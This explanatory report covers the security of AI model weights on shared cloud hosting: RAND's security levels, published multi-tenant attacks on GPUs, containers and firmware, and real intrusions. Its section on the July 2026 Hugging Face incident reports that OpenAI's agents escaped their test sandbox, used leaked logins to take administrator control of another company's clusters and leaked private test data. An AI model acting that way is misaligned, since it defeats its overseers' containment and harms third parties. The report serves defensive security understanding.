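# Security of AI Model Weights on Shared Cloud Infrastructure, and Who Pays for It

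## What does it mean to keep model weights on a shared cloud?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The companies that train the leading models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep and run many of their weights on machines that belong to cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These providers also rent machines to many other customers. Each customer is called a tenant, and under multi-tenant hosting several tenants share machines, networks, storage or management systems. Whether a thief can get a developer's weights then depends on the developer's precautions, the provider's precautions and, to some degree, the other tenants. Each party pays for its own precautions, but the harm from a theft can fall on others.

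### Why a copy is enough

A language model produces text by running its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them until the model predicts its training data well. The trained model consists only of these weights and a fairly short description of how the arithmetic fits together (the architecture). Both can be used on machines other than the ones that trained the model.

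Producing a model's weights is the expensive part. In its 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only two more things: the computing power to run the model, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. These models have long since been surpassed, but the figures show how much less a thief spends than the developer. The thief also escapes whatever the developer does to monitor, restrict or cut off users.

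Amazon launched an open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), users can run it on their own servers as well as on Amazon's cloud. Amazon chose to allow this by publishing the weights, but a thief with a closed model's weights could also run that model on their own servers, without anyone's consent.

A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The weights work offline, every copy is as good as the original, and training a new model does not disable the old one. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta and Mistral. A stolen model presumably loses value as newer models overtake it, but that takes time and does not remedy the theft.

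Weights are also large. Developers seldom publish the number of parameters (individual weights) in their best models, but one trillion makes a convenient round figure. If each takes up one byte, as in the eight-bit number formats that are now spreading, then

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte,

and sixteen-bit formats double that. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries a terabyte in about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second it takes about 22 hours, and at 1 megabit per second about three months. RAND accordingly treats size as a help to the defender, since a copy this big is easier to notice or to slow down.

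### The layers of a shared data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), intended as a basis for later guidelines. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management. Model weights are present in most of the data centre.

The bottom layer is the accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU built for the arithmetic of AI models. While a model runs, its weights sit in fast memory packaged with the chip, and the chip often has to load them again for each token. A terabyte of weights generally spreads over several accelerators. To keep expensive chips busy, a provider may split one accelerator among several tenants at once. Tenants may also take turns, and then the next tenant can find remnants of the previous tenant's data unless the provider clears the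 memory properly.

The host is the server that houses the accelerators. It also contains ordinary processors, main memory, local disks and a small management chip that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the machine remotely. A tenant may rent the whole host, or only part of it while other customers use the rest. Even a tenant who rents the whole host is probably not its first. Firmware, the built-in software beneath the operating system, remains when everything above it is reinstalled, so a change of tenant does not necessarily remove everything earlier tenants left on the machine.

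A hypervisor is software that divides a host into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Containers are lighter packages, and those on one host usually share the core of a single operating system. Guo and Tomlinson list breakout as the danger of dividing a host this way, meaning that an attacker escapes from a container or virtual machine to the host underneath or to adjacent memory.

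Very fast links connect the accelerators within a server or rack, and a second network connects the racks. Many of these links let one machine read and write another's memory directly, because chips must constantly exchange updates when training a large model. Tenants may share the switches and cables, with the provider configuring where each tenant's traffic can go. RAND takes some comfort from the size of weights, but size offers less protection inside a data centre because the network is built to move huge volumes quickly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that insiders can get data out fast. Some training runs now span several data centres, so weights may also travel between sites.

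Storage holds the weights when nobody is running them. It also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the half-trained model that a training run saves regularly so that it can resume after a hardware failure. In the largest centres, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly. Much of this goes into object storage, a service that spreads data over a very large pool of disks. Tenants share the service and rely mostly on permission rules and encryption keys to keep their data separate.

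The provider manages all of this through its control plane, the systems that create virtual machines, schedule jobs, check identities and keep logs. A tenant can rent machines that no other tenant uses and still depend on the same control plane as everyone else.

### Four hosting arrangements

How much of this a developer shares, and who has the weights in hand, varies with the arrangement.

A developer may rent a large block of capacity, ideally a reserved cluster, and train on it. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and chips to train and run its Claude models, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). Even if it leaves the machines idle, Anthropic must pay the three big providers at least $114.5 billion for Google (up to 2033), $110 billion for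 Amazon (up to 2036) and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. OpenAI also trains on Amazon's cloud, according to unwire.hk's *AWS re:Invent 2026 Sam Altman 現身 AWS 與 OpenAI 擴大 AI 合作* (2026). The developer normally holds the weights, meaning that it controls the accounts and decides where copies go, but the provider owns the disks and chips. Committing to pay for capacity also does not by itself guarantee physical separation from other tenants.

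Serving a finished model from a cloud's catalogue moves the weights a step further from their owner. The main catalogues are Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI with its Model Garden, and Microsoft Foundry. Customers pick a model, send requests and pay through their existing cloud account, while the weights stay out of their sight. By December 2026 the leading closed models had spread widely across rival clouds:

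- Claude runs on all three. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*, reported its general availability on Microsoft's cloud in June.
- OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra among them, run on Bedrock, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 1 December. Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute them had expired in April, according to KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.
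- Google Cloud began offering Astra and two other OpenAI models in October, at first to selected customers in a private preview. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) describes Google Cloud as processing the requests in at least some of these uses.

Alba and colleagues report that sales through the three clouds made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

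For a model in a cloud catalogue, it is less clear who holds the weights than who runs the service. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced that customers there can now choose between a deployment managed by Google and one managed by Anthropic, so the same model on the same cloud can have different operators. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), Claude can now also run in customers' own data centres, on machines that Amazon installs and operates to security requirements set by Anthropic. The announcement does not specify who holds the weights. But accelerators need a copy of a model to run it, so the weights must be in the customer's building in some form, on equipment that neither Anthropic nor the customer operates.

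Hubs and inference platforms, of which Hugging Face is the best known, store many developers' models in one place. The platform may itself be a tenant of a larger cloud, which puts two layers of sharing between a developer and the hardware. Many of the models on a hub are public, and RAND observes that there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies of a model that everyone can download. The concern is the private models stored alongside them. Anyone who can upload a model can upload a malicious one, and Guo and Tomlinson report that such incidents on Hugging Face have increased significantly.

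Finally, some smaller clouds, such as CoreWeave, specialise in renting out GPUs. Much as in a training cluster at Amazon or Google, the developer controls the weights and the provider owns the machines. However, the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers, and that customers may put quick access ahead of security because computing power is scarce. This is more a plausible worry than a finding, since the brief names no such company and offers no measured comparison. A young provider without old systems to maintain could in principle do better.

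### The three-way trust dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson use the phrase "trust dilemma" for the position of three parties who need one another and have reasons for suspicion. They take it from documentation by Nvidia, which sells hardware meant to ease the problem. The parties are the users who send data to a model, the model's owner, and the operator of the data centre. (The draft calls the users "tenants/users"; a developer that rents machines is of course a tenant too.)

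Users want their data and applications to stay private from the developer as well as the cloud provider. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep the prompts and responses of its most powerful models for 30 days to help it spot cyberattacks, and customers objected. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, describes a compromise from that November in which customers may keep the records on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys, while the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to scan the records from time to time. The same measure can reassure one party and draw objections from another, as the developer's monitoring for misuse did here.

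The developer worries about its weights. The draft mentions sabotage at this point and theft elsewhere. Either could come from a neighbouring tenant or an insider at the provider. A user can also try to imitate the model by training another on its answers, which requires no access to the weights. Anthropic also raises a commercial concern. In its filing, it describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and complains that they can see its prices and terms. This complaint is about business information, and Alba and colleagues report no suggestion that a provider has misused weights.

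The cloud provider runs code it did not write for customers it mostly does not know, any of whom might attack the data centre or the other tenants. The provider therefore wants to inspect what runs on its machines, while a developer with valuable weights wants the provider to see as little as possible. The industry's shared responsibility model divides security duties between the two but does not give either a way to check on the other.

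### Attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on the attacker. RAND's report, which drew on interviews with more than 30 experts, sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. The last column of the table below gives one or two of the many measures RAND adds at each level.

| Level | Attacks that it should withstand | Typical attackers | Examples of added measures |
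|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a modest effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through interfaces that hinder copying |
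| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, in a handful of operations | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

Confidential computing, in the SL4 row, means processing data inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator is meant to be unable to read.

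RAND intended the levels as a calibration aid, not a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were far apart on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Renting from a cloud may give up some security, but RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of basic protections just by using modern platforms and cloud providers.

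A security level describes a system rather than a whole company. RAND points out that attackers can still steal weights from an otherwise well-defended organisation if a less secure copy exists somewhere else. A developer whose models run on three large clouds, and now in customers' own buildings, therefore has to protect the weights in all of those places. If it meets SL3 in its training cluster but serves the same weights from a host that only reaches SL2, the weights are protected only to SL2.

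## How can someone who controls one tenant reach another tenant's weights?

Almost anyone can become a tenant of a cloud provider by opening an account, and an attacker can also take over someone else's account. To reach another tenant's weights, the attacker must then get past isolation, the hardware and software barriers that keep one tenant from reading or changing what belongs to another. Security researchers have got through these barriers in several places. They often stop once they control a machine, so readers may have to infer from the results that an attacker could also steal another tenant's weights.

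### Escaping from a container

Many AI services run their customers' jobs in containers. A container needs help from the host to use a GPU, and on Nvidia's chips this help usually comes from the Nvidia Container Toolkit, software that connects each new container to the GPU and its drivers. In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company that Google now owns, found a serious flaw in the toolkit and estimated that it affected over 35% of cloud environments.

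The toolkit handles files supplied by the customer, with the host's privileges, before all of the container's restrictions are in force. In the 2024 flaw (CVE-2024-0132), the toolkit checked where certain files were and used them a little later, so a malicious container could swap them in the meantime. The container could then read the host's entire file system, and the researchers used that access to gain full control of the host.

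Nvidia released a fix within a month, but it was incomplete. Wiz credits Nvidia's security team with finding this, and Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported the same problem. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixes the original vulnerability and the bypass of the first fix, so anyone who had patched in September 2024 had to patch again.

Wiz found that attackers could exploit the flaw at several cloud providers, which it did not name. At some of them, an attacker could have taken over a cluster shared by several tenants. Even gVisor, a Google product that wraps containers in an extra layer of protection, did not fully stop the attack.

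Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a second flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the customer's container, which let the customer run code with full control of the host. Wiz reported the flaw through a hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia announced the fix, version 1.17.8, in July.

In its demonstration, Wiz ran a harmless command on the host but did not show the theft of another customer's model. It argues that a malicious customer of a managed AI service could go on to steal the models of every other customer on the same hardware. This seems right for any weights the host stores or processes in readable form, since whoever fully controls a host can generally read its disks and memory. Nvidia's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), also lists information disclosure and data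 tampering among the possible results.

How much an attacker gains by escaping a container depends on the host, the machine that runs the containers, which is often itself a virtual machine. If each tenant has its own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes a container is still inside their own, and needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to get out of it. Hypervisors have had such flaws, but neither toolkit flaw lets an attacker out of a virtual machine. Wiz therefore advises never relying on containers alone and having at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation. The danger is greatest in services that run several customers' containers on one machine. The 35% figure is little help in judging how common those services are, because it also covers companies that run only their own software.

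### Malicious models and over-broad permissions

Wiz began studying the toolkit because of its earlier work on AI platforms, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. It had found that these platforms tended to run models and training jobs as containers in shared environments, with several customers' applications on the same GPU. An attacker needs no special trick to run code there, because the platforms are designed to run customers' code.

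An attacker's code can arrive inside a model file. Pickle, a file format long popular for models, can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only data, which removes that danger, but a platform that accepts customers' containers still has to run whatever code is in them.

The barrier that then has to hold is the set of permissions around the job, including what it can ask of the control plane and of services that all tenants share. In 2024 it failed on all three platforms:

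- On Hugging Face, the researchers uploaded a malicious Pickle model to the service that runs models for customers. Over-broad permissions let them take on the identity of the underlying machine and gain further privileges in the cluster, which put other customers' private models at risk.
- On Replicate, a malicious model gave them a way to read and alter other customers' prompts and results, through a queue that the customers shared.
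- On SAP AI Core, they started with an ordinary training job and ended up as administrators of the cluster, with access to customers' private AI files and cloud credentials.

The three companies fixed these flaws before Wiz published them.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, came closer to stealing weights in its November 2024 work on Google's Vertex AI. It deployed a malicious model in a test project and used the deployment's broad permissions to copy the project's other fine-tuned models, including adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that specialise a large language model for a task. Google has since fixed the problem. The attack stayed within a single customer's project and did not cross from one tenant to another. A company could face a similar attack if an employee downloaded a poisoned model from a public hub and deployed it next to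 the company's own models.

Each platform sets its own permissions, so patching one does not prevent the same mistake on another. In 2025 Wiz wrote that similar container escapes had given access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. An attacker can also combine the two routes. One who escapes from a container may find the host's credentials for the control plane and use them against the service's management systems, and then it matters much less which machine the victim is on.

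### Data left in accelerator memory

A GPU contains many small processing units, each with a small amount of fast memory (called local memory) for the numbers it is working on. Programs take turns using this memory, and some chips did not clear it between programs.

*LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the American security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports tests on 11 devices from seven chip makers. Chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm leaked data. The tested devices from Nvidia, Intel, Arm and Imagination did not, although Google later found the leak on other Imagination chips. Nvidia and Arm confirmed that their devices were unaffected. Trail of Bits suggests that Nvidia may have benefited from earlier research that found similar leaks in its GPUs.

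The team then built a program that listened in on another user's conversation with a language model. On a large AMD graphics card, it collected about 181 megabytes per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answers with few errors. The researchers tested it on a slightly modified victim program, in which they had replaced one routine with their own version, which they considered more typical of optimised software.

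The result for weights was much weaker. The model had about 33 layers, and the program picked up roughly 2.5 megabytes of weights from each:

33 layers × 2.5 MB ≈ 80 MB.

A model of this size (seven billion parameters at about five bits each) takes up more than four gigabytes, so the stolen data amounted to about 2% of it. This was enough to identify which public model the victim was using, and the attacker could then download the rest, which would not be possible with a closed model. Trail of Bits judged even the weights of the final layer, about 128 megabytes, too large to steal in full.

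It is unclear how far this applied to large clouds. Trail of Bits thought that providers such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to let customers share a GPU in the way the attack needs, but it had no conclusive evidence. It did observe the leak on multi-user Linux servers, including between containers. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, reports that the researchers believe machine-learning systems in data centres may be affected too.

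The leak also still needs to be mitigated on some chips. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a bulletin last revised in July 2025, covers several of its data-centre accelerators, including the MI300X. AMD's remedy, available since 2024, is a mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears the GPU's registers between programs. The mode is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. A tenant on shared AMD hardware therefore depends on the provider to switch it on, and the most heavily shared machines slow down the most. Apple fixed the leak in its newer chips, Qualcomm issued a patch for some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023.

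### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals what another program is doing. For example, two programs that share a cache slow each other down, and one can learn something about the other by measuring the delays. The attacker doesn't break memory protection in the ordinary sense, because it only measures time.

*Leaky DNN* (2020) inferred a network's layers and their settings from the delays that arise when a GPU switches between programs. *Spy in the GPU Box* (2023) worked across two linked GPUs in the same server and inferred the number of neurons in a layer from the traffic in a shared cache. Both studies recovered architecture, and neither recovered a full set of weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites them as having leaked a model's "parameters", which could be read as weights.

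Full weights should be much harder to extract. A network's layout fits into a few lines of text, whereas a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. Even a noise-free signal of one megabit per second would take months to carry that much, and timing signals are noisy. The architecture still has some value to a thief, who needs it to run stolen weights.

Side channels also help with other attacks. For example, the attack in GPUBreach relies on a timing signal to learn where the GPU has put certain data. No single patch removes such signals, because they come from sharing hardware. Renting a whole server removes the signals that arise only when another customer uses the same chip or the links inside the server.

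### Flipping bits in memory

Graphics memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing. If a program reads one row of memory cells rapidly enough, the neighbouring row can lose so much charge between refreshes that some of its bits flip. This effect, known as Rowhammer, has affected ordinary computer memory for over a decade. It undermines isolation because an attacker can change another tenant's memory, without permission to write to it, by reading their own.

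Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to show this on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's A6000, which is common in workstations and also available from clouds. They produced only eight flipped bits, across four sections of the memory. But one bit can be enough to ruin a model. The weights in their test were 16-bit numbers of the form

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024),

where e takes up five bits and m takes up ten. Flipping the highest bit of e from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, and the calculations that depend on it turn into nonsense.

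The accuracy of five well-known image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1% or less. ResNet50, the most accurate of them, dropped from 80.26% to 0.02%. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were enough on average to cut accuracy by more than 99%. The team tested four of its bit flips, and the two that hit less important digits did almost no harm.

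GPUHammer works only if the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU and error-correcting memory (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra check bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. Turning it on stopped the attack, but used about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning applications by 3% to 10%. The attack caused no flips in tests on two other Nvidia GPUs, the data-centre A100 and a laptop RTX 3080.

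GPUHammer only damaged weights, but GPUBreach, which Lin, Yan and colleagues published in May 2026, also copies them. It targets the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. The attacker's program flips a bit in its own page table and can then read and write all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues used this to copy weights from a running language-model server on an A6000 with ECC off. After some hours of preparation, gaining access took less than 20 seconds.

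They also stole encryption keys, which was harder because a key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. They succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 attempts. Copying the card's entire memory takes more than ten seconds, which is far too slow to catch a key but fast enough to steal weights, because weights stay in memory for as long as the model is running. Finally, the team went from the GPU to full control of the host, even with the standard hardware protection against misbehaving devices switched on. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

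ECC would still have stopped GPUBreach, but two cloud providers were offering A6000 and A4000 machines with it off by default. ECC later proved insufficient too, when *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a far more intense way of disturbing the memory. On the A6000, GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte and GPUBreach 45; with ECC off, GPUThor produced 114,488. With that many flips, two or three are much more likely to land in the same small block of data. The ECC on these cards can repair one error per block and detect two without repairing them, but it can miss three or "correct" them wrongly.

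With ECC on, GPUThor caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error stops all work on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker can repeatedly interrupt other tenants' work. GPUThor also took full control of the host after about four days of preparation. The test machine had no other tenants, so nobody has yet shown the theft of another tenant's weights with ECC on. However, the attack uses the same kind of access to GPU memory that GPUBreach used to copy weights, so I would not want to rely on ECC to prevent such a theft.

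Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for American research, told its members that the attack had no entry in the public catalogue of flaws. The weakness is in the memory chips, so a conventional patch would be difficult. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction and better protection within the memory, and suggest that administrators watch for sudden jumps in corrected errors.

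For the largest models, the most important limit on these attacks is the type of memory. All of the attacks worked on cards with GDDR6 memory, but the biggest data-centre accelerators use HBM. GPUThor caused no flips on the HBM devices or the newer GDDR6 cards that the team tested. That is reassuring for a developer who serves a frontier model from HBM accelerators, but much less so for a smaller company with a private model on a rented A6000. The absence of flips so far also does not prove that these devices are safe, since ECC looked sufficient until August 2026.

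Splitting the memory between tenants may help as well. GPUHammer predicts that Nvidia's method of partitioning a GPU would defeat its attack, because it keeps different tenants' data out of the same section of memory. GPUBreach lists the effect of partitioning on its newer attack as unknown.

### Firmware from an earlier customer

One customer's changes to firmware can remain when the next customer arrives, even on a bare-metal server, which is a physical machine rented whole to one customer. In 2019 Eclypsium, a firmware security company, rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud and made a small, harmless change to the firmware of its management chip. It returned the server, later managed to rent the same one again, and found the change still there.

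The cleaning between customers failed. IBM had removed an extra user account that the researchers had created on the chip, but had not rewritten the firmware. Malicious firmware might have let an earlier customer interfere with the next customer's machine or spy on it, though Eclypsium did neither and took no one's data. IBM responded by reinstalling the factory firmware before each new rental. Other providers may or may not do the same, and a tenant has little means of checking.

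### The routes compared

| Route | Barrier that failed | What researchers reached | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container escape (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23266) | Boundary between container and host | Full control of the host; no theft of a neighbour's model shown | Fixed in toolkit versions 1.17.4 and 1.17.8; older versions remain vulnerable |
| Malicious model or job on Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core | Permissions in the cluster and shared services | Prompts and results, private files and credentials; private models at risk | Fixed by the three companies; similar flaws found elsewhere since |
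| Malicious model on Vertex AI | Permissions within one customer's project | Weights of fine-tuned models in that project | Fixed by Google |
| Leftover data (LeftoverLocals) | Clearing of scratch memory | Another user's chat answers; about 2% of a small model's weights | Fixes for many chips; AMD's is off by default |
| Side channels | Separation of activity on shared chips and links | Architecture only | No general fix; less sharing reduces the signals |
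| GPUHammer | Physical separation of memory rows | Corrupted weights | Stopped by ECC |
| GPUBreach | Memory rows and page tables | A language model's weights, encryption keys, control of the host | Stopped by ECC |
| GPUThor | ECC, in addition to the above | Crashes and control of the host, on a machine without other tenants | No complete fix for vulnerable GDDR6 cards; no flips seen on HBM |
| Leftover firmware | Cleaning between bare-metal customers | A harmless change that survived; no data taken | Fixed by IBM; practice elsewhere varies or is unknown |

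## Has a neighbour's weak security exposed others in practice?

Researchers found the flaws described so far, but criminals, government spies and, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents have also broken into shared platforms. Some of these intruders reached many customers' data, but no theft of model weights has been reported in any of the incidents below. Where the way in is known, the intruders mostly exploited the provider's mistakes or the victims' own lost passwords rather than a neighbour's weak security.

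### Two intrusions at Hugging Face

Hugging Face customers run small demonstration apps on its Spaces service. They store any passwords or access tokens an app needs, for example to load a private model, on the platform as "secrets". An intruder may have read some of these secrets, according to Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* of 31 May 2024. The company revoked some tokens, moved the secrets into a key management service and abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which made later token use easier to trace.

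A stolen token gives a thief the same access it gives its owner, so a thief could have used one to download a private model until Hugging Face revoked the token. The disclosure mentions no such download, but it also omits how the intruder got in. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* described the number of affected users as unconfirmed.

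Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* (2024) suggests one possible explanation. The previous December, security researchers had reported flaws in Gradio, Hugging Face's toolkit for building such apps. Hugging Face patched the toolkit, but some apps on Spaces remained vulnerable long afterwards. No one has confirmed that the intruder used these flaws. If the intruder did, customers with outdated apps probably exposed their own secrets rather than their neighbours'.

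The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face went much further. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Some of the AI agents in the test escaped the environment meant to contain them and searched Hugging Face for the solutions. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

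The agents got into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they also used logins that other Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. They then gained administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's clusters.

Even so, the agents accessed little customer content, according to the later Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face found that they had opened five datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and read some records of search queries. It found no effect on other customers' models. OpenAI reports that agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

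The agents were looking for test answers, which probably limited the damage more than any barrier between customers did. A thief with the same access who wanted private models might well have taken some.

A careless tenant did play a part, though on a different cloud. One customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power for AI, had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal maintains in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that its isolation held and that no other customer's workloads were affected. Its technology chief told Axios the same (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

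Modal has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Hugging Face and OpenAI also say the foothold was inside one customer's application. So that customer's carelessness apparently didn't harm other Modal customers, though it did help an attack on a company elsewhere.

### A stolen key and stolen passwords

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Microsoft's cloud. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

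When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail service accepts the token as proof of identity. The group had somehow obtained one of these keys, so it could make tokens for other people's accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The group did not get in by stealing the victims' passwords or through a neighbour. The Board called the intrusion preventable and judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still did not know. The group took email, not model weights, but weights in a service that trusted the same signing key would have been just as exposed.

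In 2024, by contrast, a criminal group used stolen usernames and passwords to log in to the accounts of customers of Snowflake, a cloud data platform. The group stole their data, offered it for sale and tried to extort many of the victims. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated and counted about 165 affected organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, though Cybersecurity Dive describes them as "potentially exposed". Ticketmaster and the loan company LendingTree were among the victims, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

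Malware on computers outside Snowflake had collected the passwords, some as early as November 2020. CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With 'Significant' Data Theft In Attacks* reported that the passwords still worked because customers had not changed them, and that a password was enough to log in because the accounts lacked multifactor authentication. Mandiant traced every case it handled in the campaign to a customer's stolen login and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

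Isolation between tenants therefore seems to have held. Each organisation lost its own data through its own login, and a tenant with strong logins faced little risk from a neighbour with weak ones. A developer that protected its weights with only a password could lose them in the same way, however good the cloud provider's isolation was.

### Stolen accounts that run AI models

Thieves also use stolen cloud logins to run AI models at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in May 2024. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the thieves mainly wanted free access to models at first, but later sold access on underground markets. By 2026, Sysdig had seen someone use an unprotected model server to power an automated attack tool.

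Google's threat intelligence group has seen a marked rise in such thefts in 2026, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. It found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. If that discount applied to a $200 monthly subscription, the buyer would pay

$200 × (1 − 0.97) = $6.

Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the account. In other cases, criminals and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and install their own models there.

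The victim pays the bill, but the thief can normally only use the model, because customers of a cloud catalogue never hold the weights. The danger is greater when the stolen login belongs to a company that stores its own fine-tuned model in the account.

### What the record cannot show

None of these accounts confirms a theft of a frontier model's weights through a fellow tenant. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice unless a log records the copying and someone reads the log.

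In the Microsoft case, the State Department discovered the intrusion using a log that came only with a more expensive licence, so customers without that licence could not consult it. Microsoft dated the first break-in to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have happened earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

Hugging Face had better material, since it recovered some of the agents' logs. Its reconstruction covers only the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover, and it deciphered most but not all of the agents' encrypted code. The companies' reports have also changed over time. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He regards such dated corrections as good practice, not a failure of reporting.

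Some incidents never become public. The Atlantic Council points out that companies can refuse to acknowledge a security incident when no rule requires them to, and cites Oracle's communications about one in May 2025. A developer that lost its weights would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. It might also not know about the loss, since in the Microsoft case only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Providers also fix some flaws in their own systems without public notice, which makes it hard to tell how long one customer's data was exposed to another.

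Outside investigators can correct some of this. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation for the loss of its key. It admitted to the Board that November that the explanation was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly in March 2024 after repeated questions. The Board ceased to exist in early 2025. Public knowledge of the two Hugging Face intrusions depends largely on what the companies involved have chosen to publish, although both Hugging Face and OpenAI brought in outside security specialists.

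### An attacker can simply rent

An attacker who compromises a careless neighbour gains access to the platform but still has to break the isolation between customers. On a cloud that is open to everyone, the attacker can rent access instead.

Let r be the cost of renting, n the cost of breaking into the easiest neighbour, and b the cost of getting through isolation. The cheapest attack then costs

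min(r, n) + b.

Suppose, using invented figures, that renting costs the attacker $100 (r) and compromising the neighbour costs $2,000 (n). The attacker rents because it is cheaper. If the neighbour improves its security until n is $20,000, the attacker still rents and the developer is no safer. If nobody can rent, the same improvement adds $18,000 to the cost of the attack.

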